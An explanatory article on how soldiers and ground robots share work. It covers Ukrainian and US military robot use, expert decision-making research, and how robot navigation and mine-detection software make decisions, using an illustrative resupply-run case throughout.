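# Human-robot interaction in military teams: the soldier's judgement and the robot's operating logic

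## What robots do in military units today

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots share work. In armed forces it mostly concerns small units in which soldiers drive, direct or watch over robots on the ground or in the air. The soldiers use professional judgement, which means they decide from experience, context and the purpose of the mission, and sometimes depart from a rule. The robots run on an operating logic, the programmed rules, thresholds and trained models that turn sensor readings into actions. The soldiers' judgement and the robots' logic usually lead to the same decision, but much of the difficulty of building, training or leading such a unit comes from the cases where they differ.

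People in the field often speak of "human-machine teams", but some object to the word "team". In the preface to *What, Why and When* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study for the Swiss defence ministry's technology office, Ladetto asks whether a group should be called a team when one member is a machine, since the word normally implies a shared goal and solidarity. He mentions "interaction" and "use" as possible replacements. "Team" is still a convenient word for soldiers and robots working on one task, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the robot has loyalty or understanding.

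### Kinds of military robot

A military robot is an uncrewed machine that senses its surroundings, moves, and does a physical job for a unit, whether or not a person is steering it. A route planner on a laptop does not count because it only gives advice.

The most familiar military robot is the bomb-disposal robot, a small tracked vehicle with cameras and a mechanical arm that a technician drives up to a suspicious object from behind cover. Larger robots clear mines and open lanes through obstacles, a job that armies call breaching. Low wheeled or tracked carriers take ammunition, food and water forward and bring wounded soldiers back. Small drones with cameras scout over the next ridge or along the next stretch of road. Armed vehicles carry a machine gun, a grenade launcher or a load of explosives.

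Russia's invasion of Ukraine has led to the largest use of ground robots so far, and units there combine these kinds. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack north of Dobropillya, in Donetsk Oblast, on a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. The operators used three aerial drones and two ground vehicles armed with heavy machine guns, and no Ukrainian infantry took part. Ryan (2026) reports that robots did a wider range of jobs in Operation Vivaldi, the Ukrainian counter-offensive around Lyman in 2026, including supply, evacuation, reconnaissance, electronic warfare, deception, minelaying, mine clearance and guarding a flank.

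These categories of robot describe jobs more than machines. In *War robotics*, Yehorov describes current vehicles as modular systems that units can quickly refit for other missions, so a vehicle that carries ammunition one day may carry a gun the next. Yehorov chairs the supervisory board of a robotics firm, but units report the same thing.

### Remote driving, supervision and autonomy

How much a robot does by itself matters more to the soldier beside it than what it carries. Three terms cover the range.

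In teleoperation, a person continuously drives or aims the robot from a distance. Ukrainian forces used it in an assault near Lyptsi, in Kharkiv Oblast, in December 2024. Dozens of ground vehicles and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots fly using video from an on-board camera, scouted, cleared mines and fired machine guns. NDTV's *How Ground Robots Became Ukraine's New Frontline Force*, citing the New York Times, reports that many believe this was the first assault by robots alone. No soldiers were in the attacking line, but Ryan points out that the vehicles still needed human operators.

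Under supervisory control, a robot acts by itself while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. A US Army artillery battalion tried this in 2026 at the National Training Center in California. *75th Field Artillery Brigade Leads Continuous Transformation at Project Convergence*, an article from the US military's news service, DVIDS, describes a small crew in one command vehicle directing two robotic followers, a rocket launcher and a resupply vehicle, and making the tactical decisions itself. The battalion's executive officer said that a section chief could now "theoretically" supervise several launchers from one vehicle, but the exercise had only one launcher.

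An autonomous robot carries out a task on its own operating logic, without a person steering it or approving each step. Autonomy applies to a particular task for a particular period, so a robot may drive autonomously while a soldier does all of its aiming. According to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026), soldiers of the Ukrainian National Guard's "Lava" regiment, part of the Khartiia Corps, sent a ground robot nearly 20 km along a set route with no operator intervening. They had first scanned the route with a laser sensor and built a 3D model of it, and on the way the robot's cameras and sensors detected the road and any obstacles.

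People therefore did much of the work in advance, and they supervised the mission while the robot drove itself. The soldiers told RBC-Ukraine's *Украина первой в мире вывела на фронт робота под управлением ИИ* (2026) that the robot's self-driving let operators think less about driving and more about mines and drone ambushes. Researchers have divided this range much more finely, into numbered levels of automation, but the three terms are enough to understand most reports from the field.

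The Khartiia soldiers called their mission a world first, and the Ukrainian manufacturer TENCORE said the same of a different mission. Both would benefit from such a claim. Novynarnia's *Бійці "Ахіллеса" випробували в бою наземні роботи зі штучним інтелектом* (2026) reports that the 429th "Achilles" brigade tried TENCORE's TerMIT vehicles with an AI navigation module in late August 2026, on a mission planned to last 17 hours. It adds that the developers are still working on driving without an operator, a radio link or satellite positioning, which readers might assume "AI-controlled" vehicles can already do.

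### Ukraine in late 2026

Most Ukrainian ground robots are still remotely operated or have only limited autonomy, according to a September 2026 analysis for the Modern War Institute by two retired US Army leaders, Colonel Dave Rowland and Command Sergeant Major Brian Hester, as reported by Military Times. The baseline for preparing a unit to work with these robots is therefore one soldier driving one vehicle with a screen and a controller.

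Many soldiers now work with ground robots. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that almost every Ukrainian brigade has a company or battalion of them, and cites Defence Ministry figures of 31,398 missions in October, or roughly a thousand a day. The vast majority of the missions were supply runs. 24 Kanal's *Українські військові встановили рекорд із застосування НРК* (2026) prints the ministry's full monthly series, which rises every month, from 7,511 in January to 14,059 in May and on to the October figure, and totals about 171,000 over the ten months.

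This series is the best count available. UA.News' *Defense Forces' ground units carried out more than 30,000 missions* reports that units log each mission in DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battlefield software, and that specialists from Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, verify the entries. Verification makes the figures more reliable than a commander's estimate. But the log counts only successful missions, so it doesn't show how many robots set off and never arrived, which a platoon leader would want to know. Each successful mission also earns the unit points to spend on equipment. This gives units a reason to record missions that might once have gone unlogged, so part of the growth may come from better record-keeping.

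Small revisions do not undermine the series. *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026), reporting the ministry's figures in August, gave 19,969 missions for July, while the later list gives 19,935. The series is harder to reconcile with the official statistics Yehorov cites for November 2025, just before it begins, which show nearly 2,000 ground-robot missions, less than one per cent of all uncrewed missions that month. Missions would have had to rise almost fourfold in two months to reach 7,511 in January, as much as they rose over the following nine months. There may have been a sudden surge, but it seems more likely that the two figures count different things.

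Military units have adopted robots unevenly. The Khartiia soldiers expect robots to be most useful for evacuating the wounded, but according to RBC-Ukraine, robots carry out no more than 0.3 per cent of medical evacuations. Most wounded soldiers still leave the front on foot or in armoured vehicles, cars, quad bikes and motorcycles.

One sergeant quoted by NDTV said that, once his unit had enough machines, robots covered up to 80 per cent of its tasks, including all transport and deliveries. Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, wants uncrewed systems to replace about a third of his front-line troops by the end of 2026, according to Mint's *Unmanned frontline*, which draws on Reuters. The sergeant was describing his own unit and Biletskyi's figure is a target, so neither shows how much the army as a whole uses robots.

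Procurement figures also don't show how many vehicles are working and have trained drivers. By August 2026 the ministry had signed contracts for more than 22,000 ground vehicles that year, nearly twice the total for all of 2025. In April, President Zelenskyy had ordered 50,000. *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026) reports a sustained need for operators, and the first schools for them were certified only in 2025.

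### The US Army in late 2026

The US Army's experience with robots comes mainly from exercises and trials. In one Army Research Laboratory simulation with 13 soldiers, mixed air-ground teams proved feasible under the conditions tested. In the autumn of 2026 the Army began to build formations around robots, and on 1 October the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered a new command for autonomous systems. According to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026), he told Army staff in his memo to work out how to fit such systems into at least six existing types of unit, such as armour, engineers and supply, and to add drone and robotics specialists to all applicable units. He also set a deadline of fiscal 2028, which ends in September 2028, for buying and fielding several types of system, including combat vehicles, breaching systems and resupply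 watercraft.

The U.S. Army (2026) announced the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, or FASCOM, the next day in a memo that named no leader, location or start date. Some of these details followed within two weeks. On 13 October the acting chief of staff, General Christopher LaNeve, said that the Army was turning its existing Futures and Concepts Command into FASCOM, under a three-star general. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) reports that each of the Army's corps, its largest field formations, will run experiments, including an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company in III Corps and an autonomous breaching company in V Corps. Separately, the Army chose four firms in July to build prototype breaching systems, and it plans an assessment in early 2027 of the unit that will use them.

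Military Times' *LaNeve to industry* (2026) reports that the US Army shut its 600-strong experimental drone battalion in Europe less than a year after launching it. Members of Congress from both parties responded with a letter of concern. Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting commander in Europe, defended the Army's preference for spreading uncrewed systems across all units, so that all of them learn, rather than building whole brigades of them as Ukraine and Russia have. If that policy holds, ordinary squads and platoons, and not only specialists, will have to learn to work with robots.

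### What a unit gains and what it gives up

The main attraction of robots is that they keep soldiers away from danger. Russian FPV drones have made the strip behind the Ukrainian front so deadly that ordinary vehicles can no longer carry supplies, relieve troops or collect casualties there. When a drone destroys a robot carrying supplies, the unit loses the machine and its cargo but no driver.

Military units also use robots for their endurance. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* quotes a source who says robots need no food, water or logs for shelters. One Ukrainian officer told the New York Times that a single tracked robot had guarded a position for 45 days. It drove back every evening to recharge, so it still needed someone behind it to supply power.

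Ukrainian robotic vehicles typically carry 200 to 300 kg per run. The maker of one, the Varkhan, says it can carry 300 kg for 37 km at up to 20 km/h, though these figures are a poor guide to its performance in mud or over shell holes. If a soldier can carry 25 kg on top of weapon and armour, moving even 200 kg on foot would take eight soldiers.

Robots still need people to run them, though those people work away from the robot. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike as needing a pilot for every drone, another operator watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, and an engineer, so a strike with three drones would occupy at least five people. Rowland and Hester argue that a brigade cannot use robots in large numbers if each one needs a soldier continuously at the controls.

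A unit that uses robots in place of soldiers also loses some ability to cope with the unexpected. NDTV reports that the robots struggle on open ground and cannot react as a soldier would, and that engineers are still working on the risk of friendly fire. A remotely driven vehicle depends on its radio or satellite link, which the enemy will try to jam.

Armies want more autonomy partly because they expect machines to survive better where communications fail and operators to be less overloaded, two benefits that Rickli and colleagues list. They also explain that people stay in charge because AI-enabled systems were still brittle in early 2024. The systems could fail in surprising ways or be deliberately deceived, and an army has little incentive to field weapons whose behaviour it cannot predict. A unit that lets software drive a vehicle frees the driver but also risks failures that the driver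 would not have caused.

### A resupply run

An invented case makes these trade-offs easier to follow. All its figures are illustrative and describe no real unit or product.

A platoon holds a position at the far end of a 6 km dirt track and needs ammunition before dark. One soldier in a covered post at the near end supervises two ground robots. Each carries 200 kg and moves at 6 km/h, so the trip out should take an hour. A small drone flies ahead of them to look for mines. The robots follow a stored route and stop when their sensors detect an obstacle. The soldier's screen shows the robots' positions and the camera images from the robots and the drone. The soldier can halt either robot, reroute it or drive it by hand.

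All three terms apply on this one track. The robots drive autonomously between stops, and the soldier has supervisory control of the run. When the soldier takes the controls of one robot, it becomes a teleoperated vehicle, and the other robot and the drone continue with little attention from anyone.

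## How an experienced soldier decides

An experienced soldier usually recognises the kind of situation he is in, thinks of an action that normally works there, and imagines carrying it out to see whether it will work this time. He rarely lists the options and compares them. Psychologists call this kind of choice a recognition-primed decision. The idea comes from interviews with fire commanders in the 1980s, which the US Army funded to learn how people decide within seconds.

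### The fire commanders

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. The officers described 32 difficult incidents (29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak). The researchers broke these accounts into 156 decision points, moments when the commander could have done more than one thing. At 127 of them (81 per cent) the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and took the action that went with it. At 18 he compared options, and at 11 he had to invent a course of action. About 78 per cent of the decisions took less than a minute.

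The researchers had expected commanders to weigh two options at a time, and thought even that a radical idea. Most commanders considered only one.

Eight of the 18 comparisons came from one fire at an oil-pumping station, which burned for a week. Chiefs from nearby small towns had never seen a fire like it and argued for days about what to do. Consultants who had fought fires of that size knew what to do almost at once, because recognition only works for people who have met that type of situation before.

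According to Klein (2008), a commander who recognises a situation knows more or less at once which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals make sense and what people typically do. He imagines carrying out the most typical action, which Klein calls mental simulation. If it works in his head, he does it. If it nearly works, he adapts it, and if it fails, he imagines the next most typical action. When the situation is unfamiliar, or events don't go as he expected, he looks for more information.

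One rescue shows the whole sequence. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down on the supports of a road sign while two firefighters held on to her. The commander thought first of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and he could see that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. A rescue strap had the same drawback, and he couldn't think of a simple way to use it differently. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind. All this took him less than a minute. But the belt was too big, and she slipped through it into the arms of a ladder crew below. The commander realised afterwards that he should have tied a rope to her wrists. He had looked for the first option that would work, which isn't always the best one.

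Broken expectations matter as much as familiar cues. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house grew very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. The fire was in the basement, and within a minute the floor collapsed. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the fire's response to water didn't fit together as they normally would.

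Military teams show a similar pattern. Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, interviewed 31 experienced people from US Navy cruisers about 14 real incidents in air defence. They identified 183 decisions, of which 103 were about working out what was going on, and this was usually harder than choosing what to do. When the crews had to choose an action, 95 per cent of the options came from recognition, and the crews compared several options in only 5 per cent of cases.

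These counts depend on what people remembered and how researchers coded it. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred many of the decision points and sometimes had to suggest the alternative themselves. They did not formally check whether two coders would agree, or score whether the commanders' decisions were right. They offered the model as a hypothesis. Chess allows a more independent test because researchers can score the moves. In a 1995 experiment that Klein describes, the first moves players thought of were much better than chance.

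### Skills, rules and knowledge

Soldiers also do a great deal by rule, and some things without thinking. The usual way to classify these kinds of action comes from the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen. According to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), he had designed a nuclear reactor control room and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits.

Rasmussen divides behaviour into three kinds, which Johnson defines in the lecture slides *Rasmussen*. Skill-based behaviour is smooth physical performance without conscious control, such as steering a vehicle along a rutted track. Rule-based behaviour applies a stored procedure, such as the drill for a jammed rifle, to a situation the person recognises. Knowledge-based behaviour is for unfamiliar situations, where the person has to set a goal, make a plan and try it. A soldier may do all three within a minute.

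Each kind uses information differently. The driver responds to signals, such as the continuous pull of the steering wheel. Tape marking the edge of a cleared lane is a sign, because a trained soldier knows what to do when he sees it. A soldier who works out from a map where an enemy could have crossed a river is reasoning with symbols.

A recognition-primed decision combines the last two kinds of behaviour. Matching the situation to an action works much like following a rule, and the mental simulation is deliberate reasoning.

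Armies rely on rules because drills are quick and let everyone in the squad know what the others will do, and because checklists catch steps that a tired person forgets. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, gives the example of Australian gunners, who let a computer calculate their firing data but must check it by hand against maps and safety limits before they fire. Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a unit may use force and against whom, also impose legal and political limits. A soldier's judgement may lead him to hold fire when the rules allow a shot, but it does not entitle him to take a shot they forbid.

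Following a rule takes judgement because a person has to recognise when it applies. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is a good rule, but it helps only someone who can tell that the roof is about to collapse. At a factory fire in Klein and colleagues' study, an officer climbed onto the roof, felt that it was spongy and ordered his men off. No one can describe that feeling to a novice, to whom every roof feels spongy. Johnson lists misclassifying the situation and applying the wrong rule among the typical errors of rule-based behaviour, and a person can make either while following procedure perfectly.

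Experts often don't notice that they are using judgement. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* recounts Gary Klein's first interview with a fire chief, who said that he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. Klein and colleagues examined 156 decision points and found none at which a complete novice could safely have followed a rule.

A soldier also has to know when to depart from a rule. To guide him, armies give him the commander's intent, which states the purpose of the mission and the end state the commander wants. If the plan no longer fits the situation, he can still work towards that purpose. Roth notes in *The Rational Analytical Approach to Decision-Making* that, under British Army doctrine, even recognising that a decision is needed takes "good judgment and initiative".

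Civilian fire commanders make similar decisions. When a restaurant fire at the foot of a downtown high-rise got out of hand, the commander gave up the building and moved his crews to the surrounding alleys to stop the fire spreading. One of his subordinates wanted to keep fighting the original fire, which would normally be the aim, but the commander's purpose was to save the block.

### When intuition deserves trust

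Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied experts whose intuition works, set out to map their disagreement and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argue that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to be reliable, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and nursing come fairly close to meeting both conditions. Predicting share prices or politics decades ahead does not meet them, however experienced the forecaster is.

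Kahneman and Klein name warfare, along with poker, as an environment that is both regular and uncertain, where good moves improve the odds without guaranteeing the result. That description is too broad to help someone decide whose hunch to follow. Kahneman and Klein also point out that most professionals are expert at some of their tasks and not at others, so the table applies their two conditions to four of a soldier's tasks separately. The entries are reasoned judgements, and nobody has measured them.

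| Task | Do the cues mean the same thing each time? | Does the soldier find out whether he was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a vehicle will get stuck | Mostly, since wet clay behaves alike everywhere | Yes, within seconds |
| Spotting a buried mine | Partly, because the enemy changes his methods | Seldom, because a soldier who goes around the spot never learns what was there |
| Judging whether a stranger is hostile | Weakly, because innocent people also run, hide and stare | Sometimes, and often unclearly |
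| Predicting the enemy's plans for next month | Weakly | Late, and among many other causes |

A veteran's sense of the ground deserves a lot of weight, but his prediction of what the enemy will do next month deserves little more than anyone else's. His ability to spot mines deserves a weight somewhere in between, and training can improve it. On a practice lane, the instructor knows where the mines are and can immediately tell the soldier which ones he missed and where he stopped although there was no mine.

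A soldier's confidence is a poor guide to whether his judgement is reliable in a given task. Kahneman learned this in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how well the man would do in combat. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he went on feeling just as sure.

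When cues are weak, people also judge the same case differently on different days, while a simple formula gives the same answer each time. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mainly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals with formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in eight, and the other 65 found no difference. These results are a good reason not to trust experience in general, but most of the tasks were noisy predictions about people, which are very different from reading a track or a roof.

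Skill also fades without practice. Bainbridge (1983) explains that operators of automated plants can find new ways to handle unusual situations only if they know the process well, and that they develop and retain this knowledge only by using it often. A soldier who has spent a year watching robots drive may have a much poorer feel for the ground than one who spent it driving.

### How judgement fails

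Several of Klein and colleagues' fire commanders misjudged fires because of what they expected to find, although they were skilled and worked in the kind of environment where intuition should be reliable. One assumed on his way to an apartment building that he was going to a trash fire, saw no smoke at the front and went down to the basement, where he found a laundry chute in flames. The fire reached the top floor before he called for more crews. Another thought he had a simple fire in a small factory building, not knowing that a much larger wing stood behind it. When a captain on the roof reported that the fire was getting out of hand, the commander didn't take the report seriously enough, and the captain had to climb down and repeat it in person.

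Shoot/don't-shoot experiments test the same weakness more directly. Participants see a series of armed and unarmed figures and must fire only at the armed ones. They shoot more unarmed figures when they have to respond faster or when most of the earlier figures were armed. Many of these experiments use students or police officers in a laboratory, so they show the direction of these effects but can't give an error rate for a patrol.

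The US Navy set up a research programme on decisions under stress after the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, mistaking it for an attacker. Time pressure is one source of stress, and Klein and colleagues cite experiments in which it left people less able to apply their own decision rules. They also cite studies in which people trained in analytical methods did better when they had enough time, but there was no sign that the methods helped when they were rushed.

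Fatigue makes this worse, because people who have slept too little react more slowly and have lapses of attention. A commander should therefore give less weight to a judgement made on the third night without sleep, even when it comes from the best soldier in the unit. Roth lists fatigue and sleep deprivation, along with noise and information overload, among the conditions that armies try to reproduce in exercises.

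### The scout on the track

The resupply run gives a scout such a decision to make. All the details and figures are illustrative.

Suppose the platoon sends a scout on foot ahead of the two robots. Four kilometres along the track he comes to a village. When he passed through two days ago, there were people in the yards. Now he sees nobody, and the track ahead has a patch of freshly turned soil about the size of a dinner plate. He stops and radios the soldier at the near end of the track to halt the robots.

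He has recognised a type of situation: a mine in the road, with villagers who know about it and have left. Recognising it gives him expectations, such as a possible second mine nearby, and a goal, which is to get the ammunition through without losing the robots or anyone on foot. It also gives him the typical action, which is to keep away from the patch, mark it and go around.

He tries out a detour in his head. The loaded robots would sink in the ploughed field beside the track. A lane behind the houses would bear their weight and add 1 km, about ten minutes at their speed. But whoever mined the track may have expected people to turn into the lane, so he asks for the drone to fly along it first.

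The unit's standing rule for suspected mines is to stop and wait for the engineers, who are three hours away. It will be dark in two. The commander's intent is for the platoon to have its ammunition before dark. The scout keeps the part of the rule that protects people, so nobody goes near the patch, but proposes using the lane instead of waiting. If the intent had been to keep the track open for ambulances the next day, waiting would have been the better choice.

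If someone asked the scout how he knew, he would mention the soil and the empty village. He might not mention that the tyre marks in the dust bent around the patch, or that no dog had barked at him. He may have used both cues without realising it, as the officer in the burning house used the silence.

He could also be wrong. A farmer may have mended a water pipe, and the villagers may have left because of shelling the night before. He is surer because the two cues fit one story, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is and is a poor guide to its quality. If a mine destroyed a vehicle last week, he will also suspect mines more readily.

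The opposite mistake, missing a mine, would do more harm. Mines scattered by drones or rockets lie on the surface or in the grass rather than in dug holes, so a scout who has learned to look for turned soil may walk past one in a village full of people.

### Getting the knowledge out of experts

Designers of robots, displays and training courses for this platoon need to know what the scout noticed, but asking him for his rules will reveal very little. A critical-incident interview gets more out of him by taking him back through one real event. Klein and colleagues describe how they conducted these interviews.

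The interviewer picks a recent incident that was difficult or out of the ordinary and asks the expert to tell the whole story without interruption. Together they build a timeline and go back over each decision point. The interviewer asks what the expert was trying to achieve, what information he had and how sure he was of it, what else he could have done, and what a novice might have done. Klein and colleagues asked what the officer was seeing, hearing and thinking at the time rather than simply why he acted, since asking why invites people to make up a reason. They also asked about rules and comparisons of options first and turned to other explanations only when those failed, which made it harder for the interviews to confirm the researchers' own theory.

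An interview using this method lasted about two hours and worked best with two interviewers. Coding each incident took another three to seven hours.

The best evidence that the effort is worthwhile comes from a 1993 study of nurses caring for newborn babies, which Kahneman and Klein describe. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. When interviewed about particular babies, they described a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at a second hospital and then built a training programme on them.

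That second step matters because people can sincerely report cues they never used. People also tend to remember the hunches that turned out well, so an interviewer assessing a scout's skill should ask about the times he stopped for nothing and the times he missed something too.

The scout might start the interview by saying "it felt wrong" and end it by naming four cues: the soil, the empty yards, the tyre marks and the missing dogs. The designer can then ask which of them the equipment could detect. The drone's camera could show the soil and perhaps the tyre marks, if the drone flew low enough. It could also show that the yards were empty, but the equipment would need a record that they had been busy two days before. Nothing on the drone or the robots would detect that no dogs were barking.

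## How a robot decides, and how fixed its logic is

A ground robot decides what to do by passing its sensor readings through a chain of programs. One labels objects in the camera picture, another records how difficult each patch of ground is to cross, a route planner finds the easiest way through, and a control program selects the action. Each program works only with the output of the earlier ones, so a cue that no sensor picks up, such as village dogs falling silent, can't affect the decision.

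### From sensor to wheels

Manufacturers publish little about the software in military robots, but Nav2, a free navigation package for research robots, contains the main parts that a self-driving ground vehicle needs.

The robot's decisions start with data from cameras, a laser scanner, a satellite receiver and counters on the wheels, which give it pictures, distances and an estimate of its own position. An error in the position estimate carries into every later step. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) reports a trial in which a wheel struck a tree trunk, the position estimate drifted, and the run failed.

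The detector is a trained model that finds objects in the camera picture. Engineers show it thousands of labelled pictures and adjust its weights, the numbers inside the model, until its labels mostly match theirs. For each object it finds, it produces a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The model contains no definition of a mine, so it relies on whatever separated mines from everything else in the training pictures, which may include the colour of the soil.

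The cost map is a grid laid over the ground, with a number in each cell for how undesirable it is to drive there. The planner adds up the numbers along each possible route and picks the route with the lowest total. Suppose the direct route crosses 20 m of mud at 3 per metre and a detour crosses 50 m of firm ground at 1 per metre. The direct route totals 60 and the detour 50, so the robot takes the detour. *OpenPodcar2* (2026), which describes a self-driving research vehicle built on Nav2, explains that a controller then turns the planned path into timed movements and avoids collisions on the way.

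Designers usually hand-write the logic that chooses between driving, replanning and stopping. A state machine lists the conditions the robot can be in, such as driving or halted, and the events that move it from one to another. A behaviour tree arranges actions in order, and the software runs through it repeatedly, trying the next branch when one fails. The tree in *The Marathon 2* (2020), an early account of Nav2, requests a new route once a second. If the planner finds none, the tree clears old obstacles from the map and tries again, and after further failures it moves on to more drastic recovery actions. One of the Nav2 trees printed in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) allows six retries.

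A tree for the two resupply robots might follow this rule, with invented figures:

```
once a second:
    if the goal or the robot's own position is not on the map:
        stop and report
    else if any object ahead has a mine score of 0.7 or more:
        stop, send the picture to the soldier, wait
    else if the planner finds a route:
        follow it
    else:
        clear old obstacles from the map, back up, plan again
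        after 6 failures, stop and report
```

A robot moving at 6 km/h covers about 1.7 m between passes through this rule. The order of the lines matters because a robot that looked for a route before checking for mines would drive when it should wait.

The last branch clears the map, which is a sensible default in a warehouse, where a "blocked" aisle often means that someone walked past a minute ago. It can be dangerous on the track, where the drone may have reported a suspected mine that the robot's own camera can't see. If that report exists only as an obstacle in the cost map, the robot may delete it to find a way through. The designer has to store the report somewhere that clearing the map doesn't erase.

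### The tin and the mine

The stop threshold is the score at which the robot acts on a detection. The platoon's engineers have set it at 0.7. On a wet morning, the robots go down the 6 km track with no scout ahead. The figures here are illustrative.

After 2 km the lead robot's camera picks up a crushed ration tin in a wheel rut. The tin is round, metallic and half covered in soil, like many of the mines in the training pictures. The detector scores it 0.8, and both robots stop. The soldier at the near end sees from the picture that it is a tin and sends them on. Two kilometres later, a mine lies under wet leaves with only a curve of its edge showing. The detector scores it 0.4, so the lead robot drives over it.

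A threshold of 0.35 would have stopped the robots at the mine, but also at every stone and bottle that scored between 0.35 and 0.7. If the track has 40 such objects and the soldier needs three minutes for each, the stops add two hours to a one-hour trip.

If the score were a true probability, the right threshold could be calculated from the harm each mistake does. Stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *D*, where *p* is the probability of a mine, *L* is the harm from driving over one and *D* is the harm from a needless stop. This is the same as *p* being greater than *D* / (*D* + *L*). If losing a loaded robot is 19 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop whenever *p* is above 0.05. A threshold of 0.7 would make sense only if a needless stop were more than twice as bad as losing the robot.

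A confidence score usually isn't a true probability. Of the objects a mine detector scores at 0.8, eight in ten may be mines, or only one in ten, depending on how well the training pictures match the ground. To find out, engineers have to run the detector over pictures of similar ground and count the missed mines and false alarms at each threshold setting. A platoon leader learns much more from those two counts than from the threshold, and should also ask what kind of ground was in the test pictures.

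A hard threshold also discards information. If a mine scores 0.4 against a threshold of 0.7, the rest of the chain treats it exactly like bare track. An engineer could instead write the score into the cost map, so that the planner steers a metre or two around doubtful patches when there is room, or have the robot slow down and send the soldier a picture of anything that scores between 0.3 and 0.7. Either option takes a little time or attention at each patch, but is much less disruptive than a full stop.

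No threshold helps much if the sensor can't detect a buried mine. Some researchers replace the ordinary camera with microwaves, which penetrate the ground. *HoloMine* (2025) tested models on a synthetic set of such images, and the best scored about 69 per cent on F1, which counts both missed objects and false alarms. The paper describes that result as unsatisfactory for mine detection.

### Outside the operating conditions

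A robot does not detect that it has left its operating conditions unless someone has built a check for this. When a robot searches a track for mines, its detector scores every picture, including pictures unlike any in its training data. A low score can mean either that the picture does not show a mine or that it is unlike the training data, and the robot acts the same way in both cases.

Mine detectors are especially vulnerable to this problem. *SULAND v2* (2026), a set of pictures for training drones and ground robots to find surface mines, lists what can change between training and use: soil, vegetation, light, shadow, season, the height and angle of the camera, and how much of the mine is hidden. Few studies have measured how much worse detectors perform when these conditions change. In an early drone study of the PFM-1, a small scatterable mine, detection was worse on pictures the researchers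 had kept completely separate from training.

Driving off-road raises the same difficulty. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* compares three ways of judging whether ground is passable. A method that used only the shape of the ground mistook tall grass and bushes for solid obstacles, and in one experiment it found no way forward. A trained method called WayFASTER mistook a log for passable ground, and elsewhere it missed rocks under leaves and drove into a dead end. The researchers' new method got past the log in two of three attempts. These were only a few trials on courses the researchers chose, but they show that a robot can err both by seeing obstacles that aren't there and by missing real ones. The first error can hold up a convoy, and the second can leave the robot stuck or damaged.

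Better maps help a robot plan beyond the range of its own sensors. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on satellite and aerial data and 1,130 km of recorded human driving. On seven routes at two sites, a wheeled robot using the model chose paths within 5.5 per cent of the length of a human driver's. Operators had to step in about 85 per cent less often than when the robot used only its short-range planner. That is a weak baseline, because the short-range planner could not plan beyond the range of the robot's sensors. Overhead maps also can't show craters or mines that appeared after the data was collected.

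Udam Silva, who manages the US Army Research Laboratory's programme on robot mobility, said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *How the US Army is Advancing Research in Robotics, AI and Autonomy* that the laboratory's vehicles can now drive themselves through dense vegetation "at operational speeds". The article gives no speed, distance or failure rate, so a unit can't use the claim for planning.

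Designers can build checks for unfamiliar conditions, and the simplest are hand-written. The Nav2 planner on *OpenPodcar2* does nothing if the start or the destination is missing from its map. *TravSUITE* (2026) goes further and gives the route planner an estimate of how uncertain the terrain model is, so that the vehicle can avoid ground it has little basis for judging. The researchers tested it on a full-size all-terrain vehicle over a snowy course of about 1.4 km. A safety operator was still the last check, with instructions to drive the vehicle past an obstacle by remote control if necessary and then let it drive itself again.

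A check for unfamiliar conditions needs its own threshold. If the resupply robots stop whenever the camera picture differs slightly from the training pictures, they will stop for rain and dusk, but if they tolerate large differences, they will drive over the leaves. The other approach is to keep the conditions familiar, as the Khartiia soldiers did by scanning their whole route and building a 3D model before the robot set off.

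### Three meanings of "fixed"

People often contrast a soldier's flexible judgement with a robot's fixed logic, but "fixed" can mean very different things in the same vehicle.

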